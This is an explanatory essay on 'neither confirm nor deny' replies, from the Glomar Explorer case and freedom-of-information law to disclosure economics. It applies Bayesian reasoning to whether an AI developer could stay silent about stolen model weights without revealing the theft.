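# Neither Confirm Nor Deny: Can Organisations Stay Silent About Security Incidents Without Revealing Them?

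## What does it mean to neither confirm nor deny?

To neither confirm nor deny (NCND) is to refuse to say whether something is true, giving the same reply whether it is or not. Governments use such replies to protect intelligence operations, military capabilities and the privacy of individuals. In the United States, the reply is also called a Glomar response, after a ship the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The phrase is older than the ship, and private companies were among its early users. OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the American government's freedom of information ombudsman, gives the example of the Boston and Maine Railroad, which in 1911 would "neither confirm nor deny" reports about its plans. Ford gave the same answer in 1916 to talk of a price cut for the Model T.

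NCND differs from ordinary reticence because it has to be used consistently. According to the Jersey Office of the Information Commissioner's *When to refuse to confirm or deny*, public bodies must give the reply every time someone asks for a certain type of information, whether or not they hold it.

Suppose a reporter asks a company whether intruders broke into its systems in May. An NCND reply would be, "We neither confirm nor deny reports of intrusions, whatever the facts." A denial ("Nobody broke into our systems in May") answers the question, and it is a lie if the company knows otherwise. "We have no comment on that story" declines to answer this time but leaves the company free to deny the next story. A non-denial denial, a term the Watergate scandal made popular, sounds like a denial but leaves open whether the intrusion happened. For example, "These reports are irresponsible and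 riddled with errors" can be true of a story whose main claim is correct. A delayed announcement ("We are investigating and will publish what we find in the autumn") withholds the answer for a time, whereas an NCND policy sets no date for giving one.

### The Glomar Explorer

The submarine K-129 sank in the North Pacific in March 1968 with nuclear missiles aboard. American intelligence found the wreck, which the Soviet navy had been unable to locate. *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release* (Bennett, 2024) recounts how the CIA set out to lift it from more than 16,500 feet down, at first estimating a 10 percent chance of success. The agency wanted the missiles and, above all, the code equipment. The industrialist Howard Hughes lent his name to the cover story that the recovery ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, was a deep-sea mining vessel. In August 1974, the ship's claw had raised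 the target section nearly halfway when some of the tines failed and part of the submarine fell back to the seabed.

President Gerald Ford approved preparations for a second attempt on 6 February 1975. The Los Angeles Times printed a first, partly mistaken story the next day. Officials asked editors to hold back further stories and many agreed, but the embargo collapsed when the columnist Jack Anderson announced that he would reveal the mission on 18 March, as Kissinger told Ford in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*.

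Ford and his advisers met the following day to decide what to say. *Matador Meeting* (1975), the White House memorandum of that conversation, records that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, argued for acknowledging the bare facts. William Colby, the CIA's director, disagreed and cited the U-2 spy plane. After President Eisenhower accepted responsibility for its flight over the Soviet Union in 1960, a summit in Paris collapsed. Colby did not want to put Moscow under similar pressure to respond. His advice prevailed, according to Unredacted (2012), the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for declassification. Ten days after the meeting, the Soviet ambassador handed over a complaint that referred only to press reports. In *Soviet Query on Submarine Salvage*, Kissinger (1975) advised Ford against even partial confirmation, because anything official and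 in writing "would challenge the Soviets".

The phrase entered the law after Harriet Ann Phillippi, a journalist at Rolling Stone, asked for the CIA's files on its attempts to keep the story out of the press. She made the request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the American law on access to government records. As Bennett explains, an agency could at the time release the records, report that it had none, or report that it had some and withhold them under one of the Act's exemptions. Walter Lloyd, who had managed the ship's cover story, devised a fourth reply that Congress had not foreseen. The passage the court later quoted states only that government involvement "can neither be confirmed nor denied". The version people usually quote adds that, "hypothetically", if such data existed, the subject would be classified.

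Phillippi sued, and a district court ruled for the CIA after reading two sealed government statements in private. In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that ruling and sent the case back. It told the district court to build as full a public record as possible before reading anything in private. The CIA therefore had to explain publicly, in as much detail as it could, why it should not have to answer, and Phillippi could then test that explanation. One judge dissented, arguing that a separate statute already exempted the CIA from disclosing the functions of its staff.

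Unredacted writes that the appeals court upheld the CIA, but the court's 1976 decision did not do so. Phillippi had conceded that a government may sometimes reply in this way, so the judges decided only how an agency must justify such a reply. Government disclosures in a Los Angeles tax case had already forced the CIA to retreat partly from its refusal, and in May 1977 the new Carter administration gave up the position and acknowledged the CIA's role, according to a later opinion by the court on the legal database vLex.

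### When the existence of a record is the secret

The D.C. Circuit treated the dispute as if Phillippi had asked for a document reading either "Yes, we have records" or "No, we do not", and the agency had refused to show it to her. On this view, the yes or no is itself information, and an exemption can cover it like any other information.

An ordinary refusal under FOIA reveals that a file exists, because the agency searches for it, finds it, blacks out what it must and cites an exemption. Often this does no harm. But if someone asks for the criminal investigation file of a named person whom nobody publicly suspects, confirming that the file exists does most of the harm that releasing it would. OGIS lists national security and personal privacy among the subjects that most often lead to a Glomar response. In such cases the agency ordinarily does not search at all. If only some of the requested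 records are sensitive in this way, it answers openly about the rest and refuses to say whether the sensitive ones exist.

In the United States, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that records exist when answering would itself cause a harm covered by one of the nine FOIA exemptions, according to the D.C. Circuit (2007), which relied on its earlier cases. Executive Order 13526 permits this refusal whenever the existence or nonexistence of the records is itself classified.

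British law is more explicit. *Part I Access to information held by public authorities* of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives a requester the right to learn whether an authority holds the information and the right to receive it. The Act calls the obligation behind the first right "the duty to confirm or deny". The exemptions in *Part II Exempt information* remove that duty, typically where confirming or denying would itself disclose protected information. Some exemptions are absolute, but under the others the authority must also show that the public interest in refusing outweighs the public interest in an answer.

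The Information Commissioner does not always accept an authority's grounds for refusing to confirm or deny that it holds information. *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, guidance from the ICO, which enforces the Act, includes a case in which the financial regulator refused to say whether it held correspondence with a company because, it argued, another statute barred disclosure. The Commissioner found that it could not rely on that ground.

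The guidance also shows why an authority that holds no relevant information may need the same protection. A requester asked the Ministry of Defence about a list of advanced weapons that it might or might not have. A tribunal accepted the ministry's refusal to confirm or deny, because a "yes" would help an enemy plan countermeasures and a "no" would reveal that it needed none. In another case, the Greater London Authority refused to say whether it held information about an official car for the Mayor, since either answer would be useful to someone planning an attack on him. Another tribunal observed that if authorities could refuse to confirm or deny only when they held information, the refusal would amount to an admission.

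### From records to security incidents

Freedom of information laws bind public bodies, so a private company usually needs no exemption to refuse a reporter's question, though other laws require companies to report some incidents. The logic of the yes-or-no document also applies to companies. A company that has had a break-in, or is suspected of having had one, may want to keep secret whether an incident happened, what the intruders took, who they were, and whether the company has noticed.

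An organisation can give up one of these and keep the others. The Glomar case is an example, although there the party refusing to answer was the one that had taken something. The government admitted the operation long ago, but according to Bennett, historians still cannot establish exactly what the claw brought up. In 1976 officials tried to split the facts more finely, admitting that the government owned the ship but refusing to say that it had sponsored the ship's mission. That position was hard to sustain because papers from the tax case already described a "recovery program" for the United States under commercial cover.

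Each fact matters to different people. Customers and investors care most about whether an incident happened and what was taken. Naming the culprit can reveal how much investigators can see. If the culprit is a state, a public accusation also creates the same pressure to respond that worried Colby.

The intruders are also an audience. They already know that the break-in happened and what they took, but they may not know whether anyone has noticed. If the company confirms the incident, they learn that they should cover their tracks and change their methods. If it denies the incident, they learn that it has either missed them or decided to lie, and the first would be good news for them. A sincere denial can also be false, because it usually means only that the company has found no sign of a break-in.

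### Why stolen model weights are different

For an AI developer, the most serious version of the question concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training and that together encode what it can do. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they condense all the data, algorithms and computing power that went into making the model. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

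A thief who copies the weights skips all of that. According to RAND, the thief needs only two more things to use them. One is computing power, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The other is the model's architecture, the structure fixed before training begins, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which the thief might infer from them. The copy then runs outside the developer's control, without the restrictions and monitoring that apply to paying users.

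When someone steals a customer database, as with model weights, the owner still has the original and can't make the thief give back every copy. But the people in the database can reverse part of the damage if someone tells them in time, by changing their passwords, cancelling their cards and watching for fraud. No similar step disables stolen weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day was "irreversibly leaked", citing news reports on models from Meta and Mistral.

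Those leaks happened in public, so refusing to confirm or deny them could not have hidden them. A thief who keeps the copy private leaves much less for outsiders to see. The developer still has the weights, so its service runs as before, and there may be no defrauded customers to raise the alarm. The developer is more likely than outsiders to notice, because the weights of the largest models take up terabytes of storage, which RAND believes makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. So only the developer and the thief may know of the theft, and silence is then a realistic option, which it seldom is after a leak of personal data.

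Whether someone has copied a model's weights is also a yes-or-no question, because weights are a discrete digital object that a company can keep on secured servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind AI progress, which sits in code, documents and researchers' heads and can slip out in a conversation. A company might never be able to say whether its know-how had leaked. The two are not fully separate, since whoever holds the weights can also work out some of the methods that produced them.

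The Glomar precedent offers only limited encouragement to a company whose model weights have been stolen. Newspapers had told most of the story before the government refused to comment, and the White House memorandum records Schlesinger's warning that, with no plausible denial available, "'no comment' will be taken as a confirmation". He may well have been right, but the refusal could still do what Colby wanted, which was to spare Moscow an official statement that it would have to answer, even if it left nobody in doubt. The company, however, needs rivals to be unsure whether a theft took place and the thief to be unsure whether anyone has noticed. Both will be as suspicious of a refusal as Schlesinger expected the public to be of Ford's, which raises the question of whether the refusal itself reveals what the company wants to hide.

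## When does a refusal to answer reveal the answer?

Whether a refusal reveals a theft depends on how often the company would have refused if there had been no theft. If it would have given the same reply either way, a listener learns nothing from the refusal. If it would have said "no" whenever it honestly could, the refusal reveals the theft. Most companies fall somewhere between, and probability theory can be used to calculate how much a refusal from each would reveal.

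### A worked example

Suppose an observer wonders whether thieves have copied an AI developer's model weights. The observer starts with some probability of theft, called the prior, and revises it after hearing the company's reply. The revised probability is called the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision.

Suppose the prior probability that a company has had a theft is 5%, so 50 out of 1,000 companies have had one. Assume for now that a company always knows whether it has had a theft, and always refuses to comment if it has. If one in ten of the other 950 companies also refuses, there are 50 refusals from companies with a theft and 95 from companies without one, for a total of 145. The posterior probability of a theft, given a refusal, is therefore 50/145, or 34.5%.

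The result depends heavily on the habits of companies with nothing to hide:

| How often companies without a theft refuse | Refusals from companies with a theft | Refusals from companies without one | Probability of theft after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 50 | 95 | 34.5% |
| 50% | 50 | 475 | 9.5% |
| 100% | 50 | 950 | 5% |

In general, if p is the prior, a is the chance that a company with a theft refuses, and b is the chance that a company without one refuses, then:

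P(theft | refusal) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

When a equals b, the formula returns the prior, so the refusal reveals nothing. Neither a nor b has to be 100%. A company that tossed a coin to decide whether to refuse, whatever the truth, would reveal nothing by refusing. This is the idea behind randomised refusal.

A few refusals by companies without a theft make it much less certain that a refusal means a theft, but removing the remaining suspicion takes many more. To keep the probability that a refusing company has had a theft below 10%, companies without one must refuse about 47% of the time. To keep it below 6%, they must refuse about 82% of the time.

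The observer's posteriors must also average out to the 5% prior across all the companies. When one in ten innocent companies refuses to answer, the other 855 issue denials, and the observer's suspicion of them falls from 5% to zero. Suspicion of the 145 companies that refused must therefore rise enough to keep the average at 5%, even though 95 of them are innocent. Each company that truthfully denies a theft thus increases suspicion of every company that refuses to answer.

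A refusal can't undo suspicion that comes from elsewhere. After the newspaper reports about the Glomar Explorer, a reader might have thought the story 90% likely to be true. If the government always refused to comment, whether or not such stories were true, its refusal would have left that estimate at 90%. If it always refused when they were true but only one time in ten when they were false, its refusal would have raised the estimate to 98.9%. Schlesinger's warning about "no comment" could rest on the suspicion that already existed or on the suspicion a refusal would add, and a consistent policy helps only with the added suspicion.

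Observers do not see b directly, so they have to estimate it from the company's past behaviour. A company that declines to discuss a rumour after denying four false ones has already shown listeners that it denies rumours when it can.

### Why silence unravels

Companies that have had no theft have a good reason to answer. Suppose all 1,000 companies refuse at first, and observers think each has a 5% chance of having had a theft. One innocent company can reduce suspicion of itself to zero by saying it has had no theft. Others follow. When half of the innocent companies have spoken, suspicion of those still silent has risen to 9.5%, so the next one gains more by speaking than the first did. When nine in ten have spoken, it has reached 34.5%. This process, called unravelling, ends when only companies with a theft are silent and everyone knows it. The table shows the process when read from the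 bottom row to the top.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) sets out the argument using a seller of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or be vague but cannot lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six", it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. A box with no label is empty. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman, whose customers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable to his product.

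The argument also works when companies differ in how much damage they have suffered. Suppose five companies have losses of $0, $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $40 million. If all five stay silent, investors value each one as if it had lost the average, $20 million. The first two do better by publishing their figures. The average for the remaining three is then $30 million, so the company that lost $20 million publishes too. That raises the average to $35 million, so the company that lost $30 million also publishes. Only the company that lost $40 million is still silent, and investors can work out its loss.

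Grossman deliberately chose a setting that favours concealment. His seller has no competitors and will never meet the same buyers again, so neither rivalry nor reputation gives it a reason to be candid, but the buyers' suspicion is enough to make it disclose.

However, the result depends on the strong assumptions that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers know the seller has the information, and that they can check what the seller tells them. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. A denial that model weights were stolen is closer to the doctor's claim. A stolen copy that turns up later can prove the denial false, but no later event can prove it true. If listeners think that a company would also deny a real theft, an honest denial does little to convince them.

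In Grossman's model, a seller whose buyers cannot check quality can offer a warranty against something they can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers assume that a seller who offers less than a full warranty is trying to mislead them. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate its customers if its weights surfaced. But a thief who kept the copy private would never trigger the payment, so even a company that had lost its weights could make the promise at little cost.

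### When speaking is costly

Economists have since identified two main reasons why unravelling may stop early, and Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* covers both. Disclosure may be costly, as Robert Verrecchia assumed in a 1983 model, or outsiders may not know whether the company has any information to disclose.

If publishing costs each of the five companies $12 million, the company with no losses still publishes, because silence would cost it $20 million. Investors then mark down each of the other four by their average loss of $25 million, so the company that lost $10 million also publishes, at a total cost of $22 million. The average loss among the remaining three is $30 million. The company that lost $20 million would bear $32 million if it published, so it stays silent, as do the two that lost more. Investors can still infer that a silent company lost at least $20 million,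 but they can no longer tell which of the three losses it had.

Denying a security incident may do an AI developer considerable harm. To make the denial convincing, the developer might have to let outsiders inspect its systems, which could reveal how it protects them. The denial would also reassure any thief the developer had failed to detect.

Observers' expectations matter as much as the cost of a denial. Suppose a theft would take $10 billion off a company's value, and a credible denial costs $1 billion. If observers expect innocent companies to refuse to answer, a refusal leaves their estimate of the chance of a theft at 5%. This costs the company $500 million, which is less than a denial, so an innocent company refuses. If observers instead expect innocent companies to deny, a refusal looks like an admission and costs the full $10 billion, so an innocent company pays for the denial.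 Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. A company that wants to refuse safely therefore has to convince people beforehand that it would refuse even if it had nothing to hide.

### When the company may not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. His answer was that investors cannot be sure a manager has any information, so a manager who stays silent about bad news can pass for one with nothing to report.

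A numerical version shows how much room this gives. Suppose that an attack is equally likely to do any amount of damage up to $100 million, and that a company that has found no attack cannot prove it. Investors mark down every silent company by the chance that it is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average damage of the attacks that companies hide. A company that has found an attack announces it only if the damage is smaller than this markdown. Let q be the share of companies that investors believe have found an attack. The threshold for disclosure, as a fraction of the maximum damage, is then:

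1/q − √(1/q² − 1)

Companies announce small attacks and hide large ones, and they hide more when investors are less suspicious. If q is 5%, they disclose only attacks that cost less than $2.5 million. If q is 50%, the threshold rises to about $27 million. If q is 100%, it reaches the full $100 million and unravelling is complete.

Suspicion can rise quickly if someone else breaks the news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extends Dye's model to cases where investors learn bad news independently. Managers may then release details to show that the damage is smaller than people fear, which reveals that they already had those details.

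Weight theft fits Dye's model in one respect, because a thief can copy weights without the developer noticing. Suppose the chance of theft is 5% and companies notice half of all thefts. Among 1,000 companies, 25 know of a theft, 25 have had one without knowing, and 950 have had none. If every company answers honestly, 975 say "we know of none", but 25 of them have had a theft. The statement therefore lowers the probability of theft only from 5% to 2.6%. In general, if the chance of theft is p and companies notice a fraction d of thefts, the probability after the statement is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). With p at 5%, this is 0.5% if companies notice nine thefts in ten and 4.5% if they notice one in ten.

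The figure would also be 2.6% if companies noticed every theft but lied about half of them. An outsider who hears the denial can't tell the two cases apart, so even a company that has never lied needs to show that it would have noticed a theft.

Doubt about what the company knows is less certain to keep a refusal from revealing the answer. In Dye's model, a manager with no information cannot show that they have none. A real company can say "we know of no theft", and people may believe it if being caught lying would ruin the company. If companies that know of no theft regularly say so, the unravelling starts again, and a refusal comes to mean that the company knows of one.

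Poor detection does reduce what a company gains by speaking. In the $10 billion example, if all companies refuse to answer, suspicion costs each of them $500 million. An honest "we know of none" saves a company about $244 million if it notices half of thefts, and about $448 million if it notices nine in ten. This is a problem for AI developers if, as RAND expects, they can monitor the copying of weights comparatively easily, because better monitoring makes a denial more valuable to a developer and makes its refusal look odder.

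A refusal can make a thief nearly certain that the company has noticed the theft, even if the public remains unsure whether there was one. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 companies have had a theft and 250 of those know it. Those 250 always refuse to answer, and so does one in ten of the other companies. Of the 1,225 companies that refuse, 275 have had a theft, so a refusal raises the public's estimate of the chance of a theft from 5% to 22.4%. The thief already knows about the theft, and 250 of those 275 companies have noticed theirs, so a refusal raises the thief's estimate of the chance that the company has noticed from 50% to 91%.

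Silence also becomes less suspicious over time if secrets tend to leak. Schaefer (2022) added leaks to Dye's model and found two opposing effects. Likely leaks make it harder for managers to hide bad news. But investors also trust a company more if it has stayed silent and nothing has leaked, which gives managers with bad news more reason to stay silent. Suppose that all companies refuse to answer and that four in five thefts would leak within a year. After a year without a leak, the probability that a company has had a theft falls from 5% to about 1%. With stolen weights, a thief who keeps the copy private removes one of the most likely sources of a leak, so a year without one should reassure outsiders less.

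### How sceptically do people read silence?

Unravelling requires listeners to assume the worst when someone stays silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender held private information and chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver had to act on whatever the sender disclosed or withheld. The researchers also asked both players what they believed, then compared beliefs with choices to separate people who misread silence from people who read it correctly but responded badly.

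The senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but the unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, as both their stated beliefs and their actions showed. Senders predicted receivers' responses accurately on average, and they withheld bad news because they expected too little scepticism. How much they withheld depended closely on these predictions.

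Even a company with a badly inconsistent policy can be protected if some listeners read nothing into a refusal. Suppose that companies that have had no incident never refuse to answer, so a refusal should raise suspicion from 5% to 100%, but four in ten listeners draw no conclusion from it and stay at 5%. Average suspicion is then 62%. This would help more with customers or the general public than with a rival's analysts or a foreign intelligence service, where one sceptical reader may be enough to uncover the secret.

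Jin and colleagues found that receivers lacked scepticism when they did not get repeated feedback. Reporters and investors who follow a company for years do get some feedback, because they see which refusals came before an admission and can adjust. But they can learn only from incidents that eventually come out. If a theft of model weights is never discovered, anyone who took a refusal at face value will not learn of their mistake. The stakes in a laboratory game are also much lower than in a theft worth billions, and its participants do not interpret silence for a living.

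### Share prices after disclosed and withheld attacks

Stock markets offer a test in which professional investors interpret companies' disclosures with money at stake. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, examined 276 attacks between 2010 and 2015 on 156 companies listed in the United States to find out whether companies hide the worst attacks, as Dye's model predicts.

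Nobody can observe an attack that stays secret, so the researchers looked for attacks that companies had kept secret for a time. They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider discovered it after the company had known of it for at least two days without disclosing it. Many companies later reveal when they first learned of an attack, and the researchers compared that date with the date an outsider discovered it. By this test, companies withheld 47 of the attacks. They disclosed another 143 before or when outsiders found them. In the remaining 86 cases, outsiders found the attack and the company maintained that the damage was immaterial.

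Target, the American retailer, is an example of a company that withheld news of an attack. Thieves took data on 40 million of its customers' credit and debit cards in November 2013, and Target confirmed the breach only three weeks later, after customers and card companies had exposed it. Sony also delayed briefly before disclosing a breach of 77 million PlayStation accounts in 2011, explaining that it had needed to fix the weakness first. The researchers accepted that a company may need a few days to do this. Their results were similar when they counted an attack as withheld only after a silence of at least 14, 21 or 30 days.

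Investors reacted much more strongly to the attacks that companies had withheld. The figures below are average share price changes after the attack became public, adjusted for movements in the whole market:

| Type of attack | Number | Over about three trading days | Over about 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld, then discovered | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
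| Discovered, declared immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Only the falls after withheld attacks were statistically distinguishable from zero. Other measures also suggested that withheld attacks did more damage, but the evidence was weaker. Withheld attacks averaged 4.92 on a severity index from 0 to 10, and disclosed ones averaged 4.32. Companies' own estimates put the damage at 1.8% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, but only 32 companies in the two groups had published an estimate, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

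On average, about 10 stock analysts followed each company that withheld news of attacks, compared with 14 for each company that disclosed them. The companies that withheld news had also reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. Executives' pay seems to have mattered as well. Companies whose top managers held more of their wealth in company shares withheld 33% of attacks, compared with 23% for companies whose managers held less.

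Investors do not seem to have read the silence as bad news while it lasted. Between ten and two trading days before outsiders discovered an attack, the affected companies' shares rose by 1% relative to the market. This fits the formula, because on an ordinary day nearly every company says nothing about cyberattacks, either because it has had none or because it knows of none. So b is close to 100%, and silence reveals almost nothing. Refusing to answer a direct question can reveal more, since a company with nothing to hide might well have answered. The share price evidence is therefore much stronger support for staying silent before anyone asks than for refusing to answer once someone does.

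In 30 of the 86 attacks that the study counts as immaterial, the company ignored reports of the attack. Amir and colleagues treated this silence as a statement that the attack was minor, which they say is how the law treats it, and found that these attacks were minor and the companies large. Silence conveyed good news in these cases, so the same behaviour can carry opposite meanings, depending on what listeners believe the company would have had to say if the truth were worse.

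The researchers used the price changes to estimate how suspicious investors must be before a company discloses an attack. In Dye's model, a company discloses if the damage is smaller than the penalty for silence, which is the probability of a hidden attack multiplied by the average damage of hidden attacks. The researchers took that average damage to be 3.56%, the fall in share price after withheld attacks came out. They assumed that the damage from disclosed attacks was spread evenly between zero and the disclosure threshold, so the threshold is twice the average fall of 0.72%, or 1.44%. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives a probability of about 40%. This suggests that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened.

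That figure is uncertain because it depends on a fall of 0.72% that could be zero, given how much share prices vary. The paper's alternative estimates range from 20%, without the assumption of an even spread, to 69%, using companies' damage estimates instead of share prices. The broader finding that companies hide the worse attacks does not depend on a precise threshold.

Another explanation for the larger falls is that investors were punishing the concealment itself. Among 38 companies that had published a damage estimate, those that withheld news of the attack saw their shares fall about 2.3% further over three days, after accounting for the damage, although the evidence for this was weak. When outsiders discovered an attack more than two weeks after the company had, shares fell by 4.8% over the following month, compared with 1.3% when they found it sooner. Investors did not punish the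 delay when companies waited at least two weeks and then announced the attack themselves.

The researchers used differences between American states, some of which require companies to report breaches, to separate the effect of hiding an attack from the effect of its severity. They concluded that withholding does not by itself hurt the share price. Their estimates are weak evidence for this, because the effect was strongly positive over three days and negative but statistically insignificant over 30. The state laws also had only a modest influence on disclosure. Companies incorporated in the stricter states withheld 12% of attacks, compared with 19% elsewhere. It remains unclear whether being caught withholding an attack lowers a company's share price further than the attack itself does.

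The sample also leaves out every attack that nobody discovered. The researchers compared their cases with industry counts of breaches and applied a statistical correction, which barely changed the results. But the correction relies on how often attacks come to light in each industry, and it can't measure what the most successful concealments were worth. Some attacks in the study were discovered because someone used the stolen data. For instance, hackers who had taken 6.5 million encrypted LinkedIn passwords posted them online to get help cracking them. Someone who had stolen model weights could run them without help.

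Other research disagrees about how markets treat attacks that companies disclose. Some of the earlier studies that Amir and colleagues reviewed found a clear fall in share prices, while others found no reliable effect. In *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, Tosun found that returns dropped and selling increased when a company's first hack became public. The reaction was short-lived, and Google search data suggested it came from a burst of investor attention. Tosun looked only at first hacks, which may explain part of the difference, although Amir and colleagues got the same results when they allowed for whether an attack was a company's first. If disclosure does lower the share price, even briefly, managers have more reason to stay silent than the 2018 figures suggest.

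People inside a company can also give a secret away by acting on it. In a follow-up study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading when companies had withheld information about an attack. Managers were less likely to trade before disclosure when state law clearly required reporting. Even if a company refuses every question in the same way, its executives' share sales may suggest the answer to anyone watching them.

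## What would a consistent policy require?

A refusal protects a company only if listeners believe it would also have refused if it had nothing to hide. The strictest way to earn that belief is to refuse any question that has a possible answer worth hiding, whatever the true answer is. The *Glomarization FAQ* (2023), which a private individual wrote for people whose questions they had declined to answer, sets out this rule. ("Glomarization" is an informal word for giving NCND replies.) Someone following it can decide whether to refuse from the question alone, without checking the facts.

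A policy of neither confirming nor denying fails quickly if it is used only some of the time. Suppose a lawyer asks a witness whether she slept with a certain man in New York, then whether she did in Chicago, and she refuses to answer both times. When the lawyer asks about Miami, she says no. She might have been refusing on principle until then, but her "no" shows that she answers when the answer is harmless, so everyone in the courtroom now has a good idea of what happened in New York and Chicago.

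Refusals also have to be consistent over time. If someone has always told the police "no" and one day says "I can't confirm or deny that", the police learn that something has happened since they last asked. So anyone who might later want to hide something has to start refusing to answer while they still have nothing to hide. They have to refuse questions on other subjects too, because someone who talks freely about their love life but refuses every question about crime suggests that they have committed one.

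Computer scientists met this problem in databases that refuse some queries to protect the people in them. UT Austin's lecture slides *Query Auditing* warn that these refusals can reveal sensitive data. Suppose a database holds three salaries and refuses any query whose answer would show what one person earns. A user asks for the total and gets $300,000, then asks for the highest salary and gets a refusal. If the highest were above the $100,000 average, the user could not tell who earned it, and the database would have answered. The refusal therefore reveals that all three people earn $100,000.

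The remedy is called simulatable auditing. The system decides whether to refuse using only the questions and answers so far, which the user already has, and not the salaries. The user could therefore predict each refusal, so it reveals nothing new. A company can test its own policy in the same way by asking whether a stranger who had read the policy, but knew nothing about any incident, could predict which questions the company would refuse.

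### Can anyone keep to the rule?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, thinks ordinary people can't consistently refuse to answer questions that might expose a secret. In *Meta-Honesty*, he imagines that he spent last night hiding a fugitive marijuana seller, and a friend asks what he was doing. Refusing to answer would give him away unless he also refused after every ordinary night. Because there are so many things he might need to hide, he could never answer any question about his life. He adds that federal agents who asked the same question would not know about his habit of refusing, and would probably not be impressed by it.

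Yudkowsky makes an exception for narrow subjects. He thinks most listeners would accept a consistent refusal to say which submarines carry nuclear weapons, or whether he wrote a document that does not bear his name. Both subjects have clear boundaries, and listeners can easily see why someone with nothing to hide would also refuse to answer.

*Consistent Glomarization should be feasible*, a reply to this argument, proposes a gentler wording. A person asked whether they went to bed early could reply that they either did or would rather not say what they did. This is awkward, but they could say it every day and still share most of their life. The exact wording matters because if the second half were "or I did something I don't want to tell you about", a friend who found out that they had been up late would know they had done something they wanted to keep private.

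The formula works for bedtimes because most late nights are innocent and the speaker would just describe those, so a listener who hears the formula can rule out an innocent late night. A company asked whether its weights were stolen has only two possible answers, and it wants to hide one of them. "Either nobody has stolen our weights, or we don't want to tell you" is true whatever happened, so it gives the listener no more information than an ordinary refusal.

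The post's other suggestion allows lying. Each morning the speaker rolls a hundred-sided die and announces that they may lie about yesterday if it came up 1 or if they did something they want to conceal. They then answer the question normally. This hides secrets well if the speaker does it every day, but someone who starts on the first day they need to lie gains very little. A commenter on the post objected that people can no longer take the speaker's word as seriously.

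Another commenter doubted that the point of refusing to answer was to hide information. They argued that anyone who asks already suspects something, and that a refusal is useful because it leaves them without proof they can act on. That describes fairly well what the White House wanted from its silence about the Glomar Explorer. Withholding proof is less helpful to an AI developer, whose rivals and intruders can act on a strong suspicion alone.

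The *Glomarization FAQ* rejects the suggestion that a person with a secret should just change the subject or lie. It argues that people can rely on someone who only ever refuses to answer, but not on the promises of someone who sometimes lies to them. A company that needs customers to trust its security has the same reason not to lie.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky objects to the breadth of the rule, and a company doesn't have to apply it to everything. Weight theft is more like the submarines than like the question of what he did last night. His federal agents example still shows that a refusal helps only if the person hearing it knows about the policy, but a company can publish its policy in advance. The FAQ was posted partly so that its author could later prove the policy was older than whatever question someone was asking.

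Sticking to such a policy is harder than writing one. In a note added in 2024, the same author admitted to getting "caught up in the heat of the moment" and telling the truth in some situations where the policy called for a refusal. They concluded that following through mattered more than working out ideal replies in advance. A company with thousands of employees should expect lapses if one person who had written out the whole rule could not keep to it for a few months.

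### Refusing some of the time

The FAQ also describes a version that requires fewer refusals. The author suggests that someone who robs banks on 1% of days does not need to refuse to answer every day. They can refuse on all the robbery days and on a few randomly chosen innocent ones. Refusing on 2% of days in total would hide the robberies, and 10% would be "extra safe".

The table tests these figures over 1,000 days, 10 of which hold a secret:

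| Share of all days on which the person refuses | Refusals | Refusals that hide a secret | Chance that a refusal hides a secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

If 2% of answers are refusals, half of those refusals hide a robbery. That isn't enough to convict anyone, but it would help a detective decide whose house to search. If 10% of answers are refusals, a refusal still raises the probability of a robbery from 1% to 10%. The probability stays at 1% only if every answer is a refusal.

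The chance that a refusal hides a secret is the share of days with secrets divided by the share of days with refusals. If the bank robber has a secret on 1% of days, he has to refuse on 20% of days to keep that chance at 5%. Randomised refusal therefore requires few refusals on days without secrets only when secrets are very rare or the listener needs a lot of certainty before acting.

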